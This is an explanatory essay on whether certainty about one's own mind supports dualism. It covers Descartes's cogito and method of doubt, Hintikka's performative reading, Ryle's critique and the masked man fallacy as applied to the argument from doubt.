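# The cogito, Ryle's critique, and whether self-certainty supports dualism

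## The question and the terms needed to state it

In the philosophy of mind, the argument from certainty starts from a claim about knowledge, that a person can be certain of her own conscious states but not of anything physical. The conclusion is that those states are not physical. A conscious state here means a state there is something it is like to be in, such as a pain, a visual experience or a felt doubt.

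Someone with a toothache can suppose that she is dreaming, and that her tooth, her body and every other physical thing she has ever seemed to see or touch are part of the dream. The supposition is far-fetched, but she can make it without contradicting herself. She cannot suppose, while she feels the ache, that there is no ache, because an ache in a dream still hurts. So she seems to be certain of the ache and uncertain of everything physical, and she might conclude that the ache must be something other than a physical event in her head.

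René Descartes (1596–1650), the French philosopher and mathematician, gave this line of thought its classic form in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) and the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He set aside every belief he could find a reason to doubt. He found that he could not doubt that he was thinking and therefore existed, and he concluded that he was a thinking thing distinct from any body.

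In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976) attacked the resulting picture of a private mind joined to a public body, which he called the "official doctrine". He argued that it rests on a confusion about what kind of concept "mind" is, and that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's.

### Two versions of the argument

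The argument can be about the person who thinks or about the states she is in. The thinker version goes like this:

1. I am certain that I exist.
2. I am not certain that any body exists, my own included.
3. If *a* and *b* are the same thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*.
4. Therefore, I am not a body.

Descartes came close to this in part four of the *Discourse*, where he observed that he could pretend to have no body but could not pretend not to exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* calls this reasoning "the argument from indubitability".

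The state version is about the ache:

1. I am certain that this pain is occurring.
2. I am not certain that any brain state is occurring.
3. If *a* and *b* are the same thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*.
4. Therefore, this pain is not a brain state.

A similar argument to the state version, also in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from how people know their own minds. When I see you carrying an umbrella, I infer that you expect rain, but I know my own expectation immediately, without inferring it from my umbrella, and with an authority nobody else has. Beliefs about the physical world are always open to revision, so, on this argument, mental states are not physical states.

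The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All whales are fish, all fish have gills, so all whales have gills" is valid, but it is unsound because whales are not fish.

Both versions share premise 3, which is Leibniz's law. In practice, people use its contrapositive to show that two things are distinct: if something is true of *a* and false of *b*, then *a* is not *b*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the law with a man holding a martini who may or may not be the mayor. If he is the mayor, he and the mayor must be in the same place at the same time. So if the mayor is across town opening a library, the man with the martini is somebody else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia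 of Philosophy's *Identity*, this kind of inference is as indispensable to our grasp of sameness as the law itself.

Philosophers also use the name "Leibniz's law" for the converse principle, that things alike in every respect are one and the same thing (Simons 1998, *Identity of indiscernibles*). The converse is controversial. A universe containing only two perfectly similar spheres seems possible, and if it is, the converse is false, at least when the "respects" are limited to qualities such as size and colour. The argument from certainty relies only on the original principle, which most philosophers accept as a truth of logic, and on the assumption that "I am certain of it" states something true of the pain or the thinker. That assumption can be challenged because "I am certain that..." and "I doubt that..." are opaque contexts, phrases in which swapping two names of one thing can turn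 a truth into a falsehood.

### Physicalism and the two dualisms

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, including conscious states, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this second possibility with the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. A picture's symmetry or clutter is not itself a dot, but two pictures cannot differ in either without differing in their dots. Physicalists think that, in the same way, any world that matched ours in every physical detail would also match it in every conscious state, including every toothache.

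So a physicalist does not have to identify everything with a physical object. The same entry mentions the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which is not obviously identical with any lump of matter, although the physical facts may well settle everything about it. A physicalist could treat pains the same way, agreeing that this pain is not a brain state but holding that brain states fix it completely. To refute physicalism, the state version therefore needs a somewhat stronger conclusion than line 4, namely that the pain is not physical in any sense a physicalist could accept.

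Substance dualism is the view that the mind is a non-physical thing, distinct from the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) separates two traditional senses of "substance": something that can exist by itself, and a single thing that persists through time. Descartes thought the mind was a substance in both senses, except that it, like everything else, cannot exist without God. Earlier Western philosophers had mostly based the case for an immaterial mind on the intellect, but Descartes based it on consciousness in general, including sensory awareness. He counted even a toothache as a thought, so his argument can use an ache in the same way it uses a piece of reasoning.

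Property dualism is the more modest view that conscious states are non-physical, even if they belong to a physical thing such as a brain or a living animal. Frank Jackson (1982), David Chalmers (1996) and Jaegwon Kim (2005) wrote its best-known defences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson has since given up the view for materialism, an older name for physicalism, and Chalmers has expressed a preference for substance dualism. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited in the same entry, 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards materialism about consciousness and 22 per cent towards dualism.

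The state version could be sound even if the thinker version is not. The two arguments have the same form, so a flaw in that form would make both unsound. But they are about different things, so the premises of one could be true while a premise of the other is false.

The conclusions "I am not a body" and "this pain is not a brain state" are independent. Suppose that a person is simply a living human animal, and that some of the animal's states, including its pains, are non-physical. Then the first conclusion is false and the second is true. This view is property dualism, and it contains no contradiction.

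Someone can also reject a premise of the thinker version and accept its counterpart in the state version. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, reported that when he looked into himself he found perceptions and never a self that had them. Someone persuaded by Hume may refuse to say "I am certain that I exist", if "I" is meant to name a thing beyond the perceptions, but still say "I am certain that this pain is occurring".

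A defender of the state version may also be able to appeal to the nature of sensations. Many philosophers hold that how a sensation such as pain seems to the person who has it and how it really is are the same, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) puts the idea. If that is right, being certain of a pain might involve knowing what pain is. The same need not be true of the self, since I could be certain that I exist and have no idea what sort of thing I am.

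### What a person may be certain of

The woman with the toothache might be certain of three separate claims, which carry different commitments. The first is that she exists. The second is that a conscious episode is now occurring, whatever its character. The third is that the episode is of a certain kind, a throbbing pain and not an itch.

"I exist" refers to a subject, something that has the conscious episode and may outlast it. "A conscious episode is occurring" does not mention a subject. "It is a throbbing pain" classifies the episode, which requires some comparison with other feelings. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, mentions an argument that knowing a particular fact means applying general concepts to it, and that a person can misapply a concept. This argument bears especially on the claim about pain.

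None of the three covers "my lower left molar hurts", because that claim requires the molar to exist. Descartes likewise conceded in the *Second Meditation* that he might be dreaming and so might not be seeing any light, but he thought it could not be false that he *seemed* to see light. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he warned that people can perceive their sensations clearly only if they judge no more than what is strictly contained in the perception, which he called "a very difficult rule to observe".

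An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how you can be wrong about which mental state you are in while being right that you exist and that something is going through your mind. During a polite disagreement, a friend accuses you of being angry with her. She is lying to cover her own anger, but she is usually reliable, so you become convinced that you are angry when you are not. You took your friend's word for it instead of looking inward, so the example does not show that introspection can fail.

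The thinker version of the argument relies on certainty that one exists. The state version relies on certainty about what kind of episode one is having, since it describes the episode as a pain. A more cautious version could use "this episode" instead, which would not require certainty about its kind.

### Doubt, error and correction

"Certain" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it describes only how sure a person feels. In *Certainty*, Moon gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. The argument from certainty needs more than conviction like Fred's, and philosophers have offered several accounts of what else it needs. Alston distinguished these accounts, and three of the terms are worth defining exactly.

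- A person's beliefs about her present mental states are *infallible* if it is impossible for them to be false. If she believes that she is in pain, she is.
- They are *indubitable* if it is impossible for anyone, herself included, to have any grounds for doubting them.
- They are *incorrigible* if it is impossible for anyone else to show that they are false.

Alston ranked these from strongest to weakest. Suppose the woman judges her ache to be throbbing when it is steady. If such a mistake is possible, her beliefs about her aches are not infallible. They could still be indubitable, if nobody could ever have a reason to suspect such a mistake. They could also be incorrigible without being indubitable. Her sister, knowing that she exaggerates, might have some reason to doubt her but never enough to overrule her. In a lecture that Alston quotes, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer claimed only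 incorrigibility. He allowed that someone who describes what is going on in his own mind may be wrong, but held that "his word is sovereign", meaning that if other people contradict him and he sincerely sticks to his account, we are not entitled to side with them.

Being unable to doubt something is different from there being no grounds to doubt it, and Alston reserved "indubitable" for the absence of grounds. Small children often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, but Alston remarked that nobody thinks this puts them in a better position to know things. He made a similar point about Norman Malcolm, an American follower of Wittgenstein, who held that it makes no sense to speak of a person doubting whether he is in pain. Alston replied that this may be true, but it is a fact about how we talk, and we still have to ask whether we are wise to talk that way.

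Descartes's standard combines the two ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997) interprets his certainty as an inability to doubt, arising from rational insight rather than brute feeling. In a 1640 letter, Descartes described knowledge as conviction based on a reason so strong that no stronger reason could ever shake it.

Philosophers use "incorrigible" in different ways. Malcolm and Sydney Shoemaker wrote "incorrigible" where Alston would write "infallible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) uses "incorrigible" for a belief that its holder is incapable of giving up, such as a mother's belief that her son did not commit a murder. Incorrigibility in this sense is a fact about the believer, and the belief may still be false.

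Alston's three terms all concern beliefs a person already has. A separate claim is that conscious states are *self-intimating*, meaning that they cannot occur without their owner knowing it. An ache that continued unnoticed through an exciting film would be a counterexample to self-intimation but not to infallibility, because the filmgoer would have no belief about the ache that could be false. Philosophers use *privileged access* as the general name for a way of knowing one's own mental states that no one else has, and people who agree that it exists may disagree about each of these stronger claims.

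### Two questions to keep apart

One question is whether people are infallible, or at least have no reasonable grounds for doubt, about their own existence, the occurrence of their conscious episodes, or what kind of episodes these are. The other is whether such certainty, if people have it, implies that anything non-physical exists.

The answers can vary independently. A physicalist may grant that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain and still hold that pain is a brain state, which its owner knows about in an unusually secure way. A dualist may think that people constantly misjudge their feelings and believe in a non-physical mind for some other reason, such as Descartes's other argument, that a body can always be divided into parts and a mind cannot.

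Some positions give a deflationary answer to the question about certainty. On a view that some philosophers attribute to Wittgenstein, a speaker's authority about her own mind comes from the rules of conversation. If she says she believes it is raining, replying "no, you don't" ordinarily misunderstands those rules. That others should accept her word does not show that she has a superior way of knowing. Ryle went further and denied that self-knowledge differs much from knowledge of others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, the difference is only one of degree, and it arises for the mundane reason that each of us is always around to observe our own behaviour.

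## Descartes's cogito, 1637 to 1644: what is certain and why

Descartes wanted to build knowledge on first principles that could not be doubted, as Euclid had built geometry. He believed that he had accepted many falsehoods since childhood, and he worried that they would contaminate any beliefs he added to them. He compared himself to a man who suspects that some of the apples in his basket are rotten, and who would be sensible to empty the basket and put back only the sound ones.

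In Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, trans. Ian Johnston, 2012), the narrator follows the method of doubt, setting aside every opinion that he can find any reason to doubt. He does not have to show that the opinion is false or act on his doubt. Elsewhere Descartes remarked that a man who starved himself because his food might be poisoned would rightly count as insane.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce later objected that this is only a pretence of doubt, since nobody can give up real convictions by deciding to. Descartes agreed that no sane person seriously doubts that people have bodies. But he wanted to know which beliefs could survive even an artificial doubt, and an extreme doubt tests that better than a mild one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares extreme doubt to a bulldozer. A light bulldozer can't be used to distinguish a large boulder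 from bedrock, because it can't move either.

### From the dream to the deceiver

The doubts of the *First Meditation* grow stronger in stages. The senses sometimes mislead us about small or distant things, but this hardly gives the narrator a reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a piece of paper. Then he remembers that he has often dreamt this while lying undressed in bed. He finds no reliable sign that distinguishes waking from sleep, so he supposes that he is dreaming and may not even have hands.

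The dream argument does not call everything into doubt. Just as a painter who invents a satyr still has to use real colours, dreams may have to draw on simple things such as shape, number and place. Arithmetic also survives, because two and three make five whether Descartes is awake or asleep.

Descartes extended his doubt to arithmetic by supposing that an all-powerful God might have made him so that he goes wrong every time he adds two and three. Rejecting belief in such a God does not remove the doubt, because if something less powerful produced him, such as chance or a long series of causes, his mind is even more likely to be defective. He then imagined a malicious demon that uses all its power to deceive him, mainly to stop his old opinions from returning. The underlying worry is that his mind may be unreliable even about what seems most obvious.

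### Where the doubt defeats itself

At the start of the *Second Meditation*, the narrator assumes that his memories are false and that he has no senses and no body. He asks whether it follows that he does not exist. He has persuaded himself that there is no sky, no earth and no bodies, but he must have existed to persuade himself of anything. If a deceiver is tricking him, he must also exist, because the deceiver needs someone to trick. Descartes concluded that "I am, I exist" has to be true "every time I say it or conceive of it in my mind". He meant that he cannot be wrong when he thinks this, not that the world had to contain him.

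Descartes published the formula "I think, therefore I am" (*je pense, donc je suis*) in the *Discourse* of 1637, which he wrote in French to reach a wide audience. The formula does not appear in the Second Meditation, published four years later. In the *Discourse*, his doubts come from the senses, mistakes in reasoning and dreams, and he does not mention a demon. While trying to think that everything was false, he noticed that he, who was thinking this, had to be something. He took this truth as the first principle of his philosophy.

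The Latin version, *ego cogito, ergo sum*, is in the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), a textbook of Descartes's system. There he gave a more general reason, that it is contradictory to suppose that what thinks does not exist while it is thinking. The *Meditations* lacks both this principle and the word "therefore", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the *Meditations* contains the fullest version of the reasoning, because it works through the steps that "therefore" abbreviates in the other two books.

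"I am thinking" is a better translation of *cogito* than "I think", because Descartes needed a premise about what is happening now. The English simple present can describe a habit, so "I play the piano" can be true of someone who is asleep.

### The conditions on the certainty

The certainty covers only first-person claims in the present tense. I cannot be certain in this way that Descartes thought anything, since he and all his books might belong to my dream. My memory of thinking about something last Tuesday may be false, and my thinking now does not guarantee that I will exist tomorrow. Descartes accepted this limit. He was certain that he existed for as long as he was thinking, and he allowed that he might cease to exist if he stopped thinking altogether.

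The premise also has to be about thinking. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi, one of several critics whose objections Descartes printed with the *Meditations*, said that "I walk, therefore I am" was just as good an inference. It is equally valid, since nothing can walk without existing, but its premise is open to doubt. I may be lying in bed dreaming of a walk, and if the deceiver exists I may have no legs.

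The inference "I seem to be walking, therefore I am" works because I would still seem to be walking if I were dreaming. Descartes gave this answer to Gassendi and repeated it in the *Principles*. The conclusion is absolutely certain if "I see" or "I am walking" refers to my awareness of seeing or walking, but not if it refers to what my eyes or legs are doing.

### What counts as thinking

Seeming to walk can serve as the premise because Descartes used "thought" broadly. In the *Second Replies*, his answers to objections that Marin Mersenne had collected, he defined thought as everything that is in us in such a way that we are immediately aware of it. He included the operations of the will, the intellect, the imagination and the senses.

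In the *Second Meditation*, Descartes described a thinking thing with a list rather than a definition. It doubts, understands, affirms, denies, is willing or unwilling, and also imagines and perceives. Perception seems out of place, since he had said a few paragraphs earlier that it requires a body. He resolved this by distinguishing seeing light from seeming to see it. He held that sensing, in the strict sense, is this seeming, which is a kind of thinking.

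On this definition, the woman with the toothache can argue "I seem to feel an ache, therefore I exist". Descartes also implied, with a rhetorical question, that everything on his list was "just as true as the fact that I exist".

The claim that a person can be certain which kind of mental state she is in is much stronger than the cogito, since she can misjudge her state and still be certain that she exists. The stronger claim needs a further argument, such as the one Tyler Burge gave in the 1980s about thoughts that are true whenever someone thinks them.

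### Inference, intuition or performance

Descartes was unclear about how "I am" is related to "I think". He used the word "therefore", described the formula as a piece of reasoning, and called "I am" a conclusion, all of which suggests an inference. But in the *Second Replies* he wrote that a person who says "I am thinking, therefore I am" "does not deduce existence from thought by means of a syllogism", but recognises it as self-evident "by a simple intuition of the mind".

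Descartes denied that he was relying on the general premise of the syllogism "Everything that thinks exists; I think; therefore I exist." He thought people learn this premise from their own case, by noticing that they cannot think without existing.

This passage is the main evidence that the cogito is an intuition, but it does not rule out that the cogito is also an inference. Margaret Wilson pointed out in 1978 that calling the cogito an inference is not the same as calling it a syllogism (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). "I am thinking, so someone is thinking" is an inference with no general premise. An inference can also be self-evident. If I know that the shop is shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday, I see at once that the shop is shut. Anthony Kenny found the same idea in Descartes's early *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, where a person can both intuit and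 deduce the same truth, depending on how they look at it.

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, in *Cogito, ergo sum* (1962; Portuguese translation 2021), argued that the inference, taken by itself, proves nothing. In modern notation it relies on the formula

B(*a*) ⊃ (∃*x*)(*x* = *a*)

which means that if *a* has some property B, then there is something that is identical with *a*. Standard logic can prove this formula, but only because it assumes that every name refers to something that exists. Anyone who puts "I am thinking" into the form B(*a*) has therefore already assumed that he exists. If we drop the assumption, the formula fails. Hamlet thought about a great many things, and it does not follow that there was such a person.

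Hintikka proposed that Descartes had instead noticed a kind of inconsistency that depends on who is speaking. Hintikka called a sentence *p* "existentially inconsistent" for a person *a* to utter if "*p*, and *a* exists" is inconsistent. His example was Charles de Gaulle, who liked to refer to himself in the third person. "De Gaulle does not exist" is not a contradiction, and it would not be odd to read it in a newspaper. But if de Gaulle says it himself, he defeats his own purpose, since anyone who recognises him will believe the opposite.

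"I do not exist" has this effect whoever says it, because "I" always refers to the speaker. The same thing happens silently when a person tries to convince herself that she does not exist, because she is her own audience and the attempt shows her that she does exist. So although "I do not exist" is not a logical contradiction, nobody can come to believe it by thinking it. "I exist" verifies itself whenever someone thinks it.

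On Hintikka's reading, "I think" names an act and is not a premise. He compared the relation between "I think" and "I am" to that between a musician and the music, which lasts only while the musician plays. This would explain why Descartes said he was certain only for as long as he was thinking. If he had proved his existence, he could have stopped thinking about it and relied on the proof, as people do with theorems. It would also explain why Descartes writes in the *Meditations* of thinking *that he is something*, and not just of thinking.

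The performance has to be an attempt to believe something, however, and having a toothache is not. "I ache, therefore I am" can therefore work as an inference but not as a performance. Hintikka accepted this and concluded that Descartes had conflated two arguments, an inference that can start from any conscious state and a performance that requires thinking in the ordinary, narrow sense.

Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, replied that the performance depends on the inference it was supposed to replace. Suppose I hear a voice on the telephone say "I do not exist". I conclude that the speaker exists because I know that he is asserting something and that whoever asserts something exists. I could have drawn the same conclusion if he had said that it was raining. The same applies when Descartes is both speaker and audience. He learns nothing from trying to deny his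 own existence unless he knows that whatever asserts something exists, and if he knows that, he could infer his existence just as well from any other thought.

Mitton added that Descartes had denied making this inference, so Hintikka had probably misread him. This part of the objection is weaker, because Descartes rejected only a syllogism in the *Second Replies*.

In a 1963 sequel, Hintikka allowed that the cogito could be an inference as well as a performance. He wrote that we may infer "I am" from "I think", provided the inference rests partly on the fact that "I think, but I do not exist" is self-defeating. Walton (1977), in *Performative and Existential Self-Verifyingness*, pointed out that "I do not exist" is enough to make that sentence self-defeating, so "I think" contributes nothing.

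Hintikka's account fits the passage about the deceiver well, but not "I seem to see, therefore I am", where the premise describes an experience rather than an attempt to deny one's existence. For that version, Descartes needs an inference from a premise he is certain of. Georg Lichtenberg and Bertrand Russell objected even to the premise, arguing that he was entitled only to "there are thoughts", without the "I".

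### Can the deceiver still cast doubt on it?

In the *Third Meditation*, Descartes asked what made him certain that he was a thinking thing, and found only that he perceived this clearly and distinctly. He provisionally adopted the rule that whatever he perceives in this way is true. In the *Principles* he explained that a perception is clear when it is "present and accessible to the attentive mind", and distinct when it is also so sharply separated from all other perceptions that it contains only what is clear. He thought that people cannot withhold assent from such a perception while it lasts.

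Two paragraphs later he seems to take some of this back. He lists his own existence alongside the truth that two and three make five, and admits that an all-powerful God could easily make him go wrong even about what he sees most clearly. But it is hard to see how he could doubt that he exists, since doubting requires him to exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that I can doubt my own existence indirectly. If I discover that my calculator is faulty, I have a reason to distrust all its results, even if I have not found a mistake in any of them. In the same way, I can suspect that my mind is faulty and so distrust everything that has ever seemed evident to me. I cannot doubt that I exist while I am attending to that fact, but I can doubt it later, when I only remember that it seemed evident.

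Several passages support this interpretation. Descartes wrote that until he knew whether God exists and could be a deceiver, he could "never be quite certain about anything else", and he did not make an exception for himself. In the *Second Replies* he distinguished awareness (*cognitio*) from knowledge in the full sense (*scientia*). An atheist can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but he lacks *scientia* because he cannot rule out being deceived. Descartes used the word *cognitio* when he called the cogito his first item of knowledge. Donald Sievert has also complained that many influential interpretations leave little room for Descartes's "eventual self-doubt".

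Wilson, Kenny and others think that the cogito is exempt from indirect doubt. They can appeal to a later passage of the *Third Meditation*, where Descartes says that the natural light shows him that his existence follows from his doubting, and that what it shows him "cannot in any way be open to doubt". Those who think the cogito is open to indirect doubt reply that he meant only that we cannot doubt such things while we attend to them.

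Another difference between "I exist" and arithmetic also favours the exemption. The suspicion that my mind is defective is supposed to cast doubt on my existence, but it implies that I exist, whereas it does not imply that two and three make five. A defender of indirect doubt could answer that I have to use the suspect mind to see this implication. It does not help to object that the suspicion would then be doubtful too, because Descartes held that a reason for doubt can be strong enough to justify doubt even if it is itself doubtful.

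The two sides agree that we are certain while we attend to the thought, but they dispute whether that certainty lasts afterward. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* reports that Descartes answered in the *Second Replies* that we need God's guarantee for arguments we remember, but not for those we are attending to.

### What the "I" might be

Augustine had already written in the early fifth century that if he was mistaken, he existed. When a correspondent, Andreas Colvius, pointed this out to Descartes in 1640, Descartes replied that Augustine had used the idea to prove that we certainly exist, while he himself used it to show that the thinking "I" is an immaterial substance.

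After establishing that he existed, Descartes admitted in the *Second Meditation* that he did not yet understand well enough what this "I" was, and he warned himself not to mistake something else for it. He then reviewed what he used to believe about himself. He could no longer count on having a face and hands, or on eating and walking, because all of these require a body. Only thinking was left, so he wrote that he was, strictly speaking, merely a thinking thing.

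Descartes had just said that he was accepting only what was necessarily true. Read that way, the sentence sounds like dualism but states only what he could be sure of so far, and he might have had other features that he could not yet be sure of. Hintikka thought that the cogito made it natural, though illegitimate, for Descartes to conclude that his whole nature was to think. If he stopped thinking, he would lose the act that made his existence evident to him, and it is easy to go from there to the idea that he would stop existing.

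In the next paragraph Descartes considered the possibility that dualism is false. He had been supposing that there were no limbs and no fine vapour running through them. Perhaps, he wrote, these things he supposed to be nothing "because they are unknown to me" were in reality no different from the "I" he knew. He said he was not sure and would not dispute the point for now. He claimed only that his *knowledge* of the "I" did not depend on things he did not yet know to exist.

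A patient who wakes up with no memory can know that she exists without knowing whether the town has a mayor. Her knowledge of her own existence does not depend on facts about the mayor, but she may be the mayor. Similarly, a person who has established only the cogito may be a living body, or she may be a mind that could exist without one. Descartes did not argue that mind and body are different substances until the *Sixth Meditation*, after he had argued that everything he clearly and distinctly perceived was true.

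## The argument from doubt: I can doubt my body but not myself

In the *Second Meditation*, Descartes left open whether the "I" he was certain of might be a body after all. He had been less careful four years earlier in part four of the *Discourse*, where he inferred from the cogito in a few lines that he was an immaterial substance, apparently by appealing to what he could and could not doubt. Critics call this the argument from doubt, and many treat it as a textbook fallacy.

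### From pretending to a thinking substance

Having adopted "I am thinking, therefore I am" as his first principle, Descartes asked what he was. He noticed that he could pretend that he had no body, and that there was no world and no place for him to be in, but that he could not pretend that he did not exist. He also noticed that if he had only stopped thinking, he would have had no reason to believe that he existed, even if everything else he had ever imagined had been true. He concluded that he was a substance "whose whole essence or nature is simply to think". The reasoning seems to be this:

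1. I can pretend that I have no body.
2. I cannot pretend that I do not exist.
3. If I stopped thinking, I would have no reason to believe that I existed.
4. Therefore, I am a substance whose whole essence is to think, and I need no place and no material thing in order to exist.
5. Therefore, I am entirely distinct from my body, and would be what I am even if it did not exist.

Lines 1 to 3 are about what Descartes could pretend or had reason to believe, while lines 4 and 5 are about what he was. In line 3, for instance, thinking is his only evidence that he exists. Concluding that thinking is all he is takes a further step.

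Descartes wrote a blunter version in *The Search for Truth*, an unfinished dialogue that he never published and that scholars have found hard to date. Eudoxus, who speaks for Descartes, leads Polyander through the usual doubts. Polyander, who has good sense but no philosophical training, declares himself certain that he exists and is not a body. If he were a body, he reasons, doubting his body would mean doubting himself, which he cannot do.

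### The masked man

Leibniz was born in 1646, so Descartes could not have cited Leibniz's law by that name, but Polyander's reasoning fits it well. My body is something whose existence I can doubt. I am not something whose existence I can doubt. So my body has a property that I lack, and we are two things. (Leibniz himself rejected the argument.)

Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Cartesian Dualism* gives an example of how people can misuse the law. Suppose I believe that Spider-Man is a hero and that Peter Parker is not. It does not follow that they are different people, and in the comics they are the same man.

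The traditional example of the mistake is a man in a mask. Suppose I see a masked man run out of a bank, and I reason:

1. I know who my father is.
2. I do not know who the masked man is.
3. Therefore, the masked man is not my father.

Both premises could be true even if the masked man robbing the bank is my father, so the argument is invalid. The British philosopher Peter Geach used this example against Descartes in 1969, in a passage quoted in Doyle's *Cartesian Dualism Does Not Commit the Masked Man Fallacy* (2022). Geach said that if a man can doubt whether anything material exists but cannot doubt his own existence, it follows only that he does not know, while in this state, that he is a material being. Bernard Williams repeated the charge in 1978, and an Oxford dictionary now defines the masked man fallacy as the "Fallacy allegedly committed by Descartes".

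Comparing two phrases shows what goes wrong. If the masked man is my father and weighs eighty kilos, then my father weighs eighty kilos. Philosophers call "... weighs eighty kilos" a transparent context because I can swap the names "the masked man" and "my father" in it without turning a truth into a falsehood. "I know who ... is" is an opaque context because the same swap turns a truth into a falsehood, even though both names stand for one man. Other opaque contexts include "I doubt that ... exists", "I believe that ... is a hero" and "I am certain that ... is occurring".

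Leibniz's law still holds, because it concerns things and their properties, whatever we call them. The mistake comes before I apply the law, when I treat "I do not know who the masked man is" as stating a property of the man. It describes my knowledge, which depends on how I am thinking of him. If he is my father, then my father has no property that the masked man lacks, even though I recognise him only without the mask.

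I could try to repair the argument by making the premise transparent. The premise would then be that the man behind that mask, whatever I call him, is someone whose identity I know nothing about. This does state something about the man, and if it is true, he is not my father, so the argument is valid. But I can no longer assert the premise without first establishing that he is not my father. If he is my father, I know who he is and have not realised that he is the one in the mask.

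Polyander's argument can be read in the same two ways. If he is in fact a body, he can think of that one thing either as "I" or as "my body". He cannot doubt that it exists when he thinks of it as "I", but he can when he thinks of it as "my body". If his premises only report these two facts, they are true but do not show that there are two things. If we read them transparently, they mean that he can doubt that his body exists no matter how he thinks of it, and he could know that only if he already knew that he was not his body.

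None of this shows that Polyander is a body. The masked man may well be a stranger, in which case my conclusion would be true even though my argument was bad.

### The same test on a pain

The state version of the argument has the premises "I am certain that this pain is occurring" and "I am not certain that any brain state is occurring". The inference fails in the same way, because "I am certain that ... is occurring" is opaque. If the pain is a brain state, then "this pain" and the neurologist's name for that state refer to the same event. The woman with the toothache is certain of the event when she thinks of it as a pain, but uncertain of it when she thinks of it as brain activity.

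The woman could be certain of something that is a brain state while doubting that there are any brain states. Similarly, I can be certain that someone is knocking at my door without being certain that any plumber is. If the person knocking is a plumber, I am certain of the presence of someone who is a plumber, although I do not know that he is one. The word "any" in the second premise can make this harder to see, because if the woman doubts that there are any brain states, it may seem that no brain state could be the thing she is certain of.

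Here too she could make the argument valid by reading the premise transparently, as the claim that there is no brain state whose occurrence she is certain of, however she thinks of it. But someone who thinks the pain is a brain state will say the premise is false, since she is certain of that brain state every time her tooth hurts.

A defender of the argument may reply that a pain, unlike a masked man, seems to have nothing hidden behind the way it feels. This may be right, but it is an extra claim about how much we can learn from the feeling, and neither premise contains it.

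### Perception and truth

Descartes invited readers of the *Discourse* to send him their objections. One was that even if the mind perceives itself only as a thinking thing, it does not follow that it is only a thinking thing. He replied in the Preface to the *Meditations* that he had meant to exclude other things from his essence only in an order corresponding to his own perception, not "in an order corresponding to the actual truth of the matter". He had meant that thinking was the only thing he knew belonged to his essence.

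Descartes defended the *Second Meditation* against Gassendi in a similar way. He said that when he called himself, strictly speaking, only a thinking thing, he was setting material things aside, not denying that they belonged to him. At that stage "we are not sure that there is nothing corporeal in the soul". He also distinguished what belongs to him from what belongs to his knowledge of himself.

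Christofidou (2001), in *Descartes' Dualism*, builds on these replies and argues that Descartes never committed the fallacy. She thinks his critics have been attacking a paraphrase by Antoine Arnauld, the French theologian who wrote the *Fourth Objections*. In Arnauld's version, Descartes says he can doubt whether he has a body but cannot doubt that he exists, so he is not a body, since otherwise he would be doubting himself when he doubted his body. Christofidou points out that no premise in the *Discourse* begins with "I can doubt". Descartes wrote "I noticed", "I saw" and "From this I knew". On her reading, he starts from a clear understanding of what can and cannot be doubted at that stage and draws a conclusion only about his knowledge of himself.

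The change to the premises makes little difference. I learn no more about the masked man from "I clearly understand that I do not know who the masked man is" than from "I do not know who the masked man is". The change to the conclusion removes the fallacy. "Thinking is the only thing I know to belong to me" follows from what Descartes had established, without Leibniz's law, but it is compatible with his being a body. Christofidou accepts that the passage does not establish dualism and says that Descartes never intended it to.

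Descartes probably meant more than this in 1637. He wrote that he was "entirely distinct from the body", without saying that this was only how things seemed to him. A page or so later in the *Discourse*, he says he has already recognised very clearly in his own case that the intellectual nature is distinct from the bodily one, and he uses this as a premise in an argument that God is not composed of the two. In 1640 he told Colvius that he used the cogito to show that the thinking "I" is an immaterial substance. Polyander's argument is almost word for word the one that Christofidou thinks Arnauld wrongly attributed to Descartes. Polyander is a beginner in an unfinished dialogue, so Descartes may not have endorsed every step of the argument, but he at least found it natural enough to write down.

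Christofidou also makes a stronger claim on Descartes's behalf, that his clear perceptions establish the "objective possibility" that the mind would be what it is even if the body did not exist. This would be harmless if it meant only that nothing he has perceived rules it out, but she describes objective possibility as genuine possibility. She also says that a thing cannot exist apart from itself, so if the mind really could exist without the body, the two are distinct. The supposedly modest conclusion would therefore include the distinction between mind and body, and it would need a premise that the *Discourse* does not supply, namely that whatever Descartes could clearly conceive while in doubt is really possible.

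### Regius and the mind as a mode

Even if the argument were valid, Leibniz's law could show only that the mind and body are not identical, whereas Descartes wanted to show that the mind can exist without the body. A dent is not identical with the car door it is in, since the door existed before the dent, but the dent could not exist without a door or some other body to be in. In Descartes's vocabulary, the dent is a *mode*, a way that some substance is. The mind might likewise be a mode of the body.

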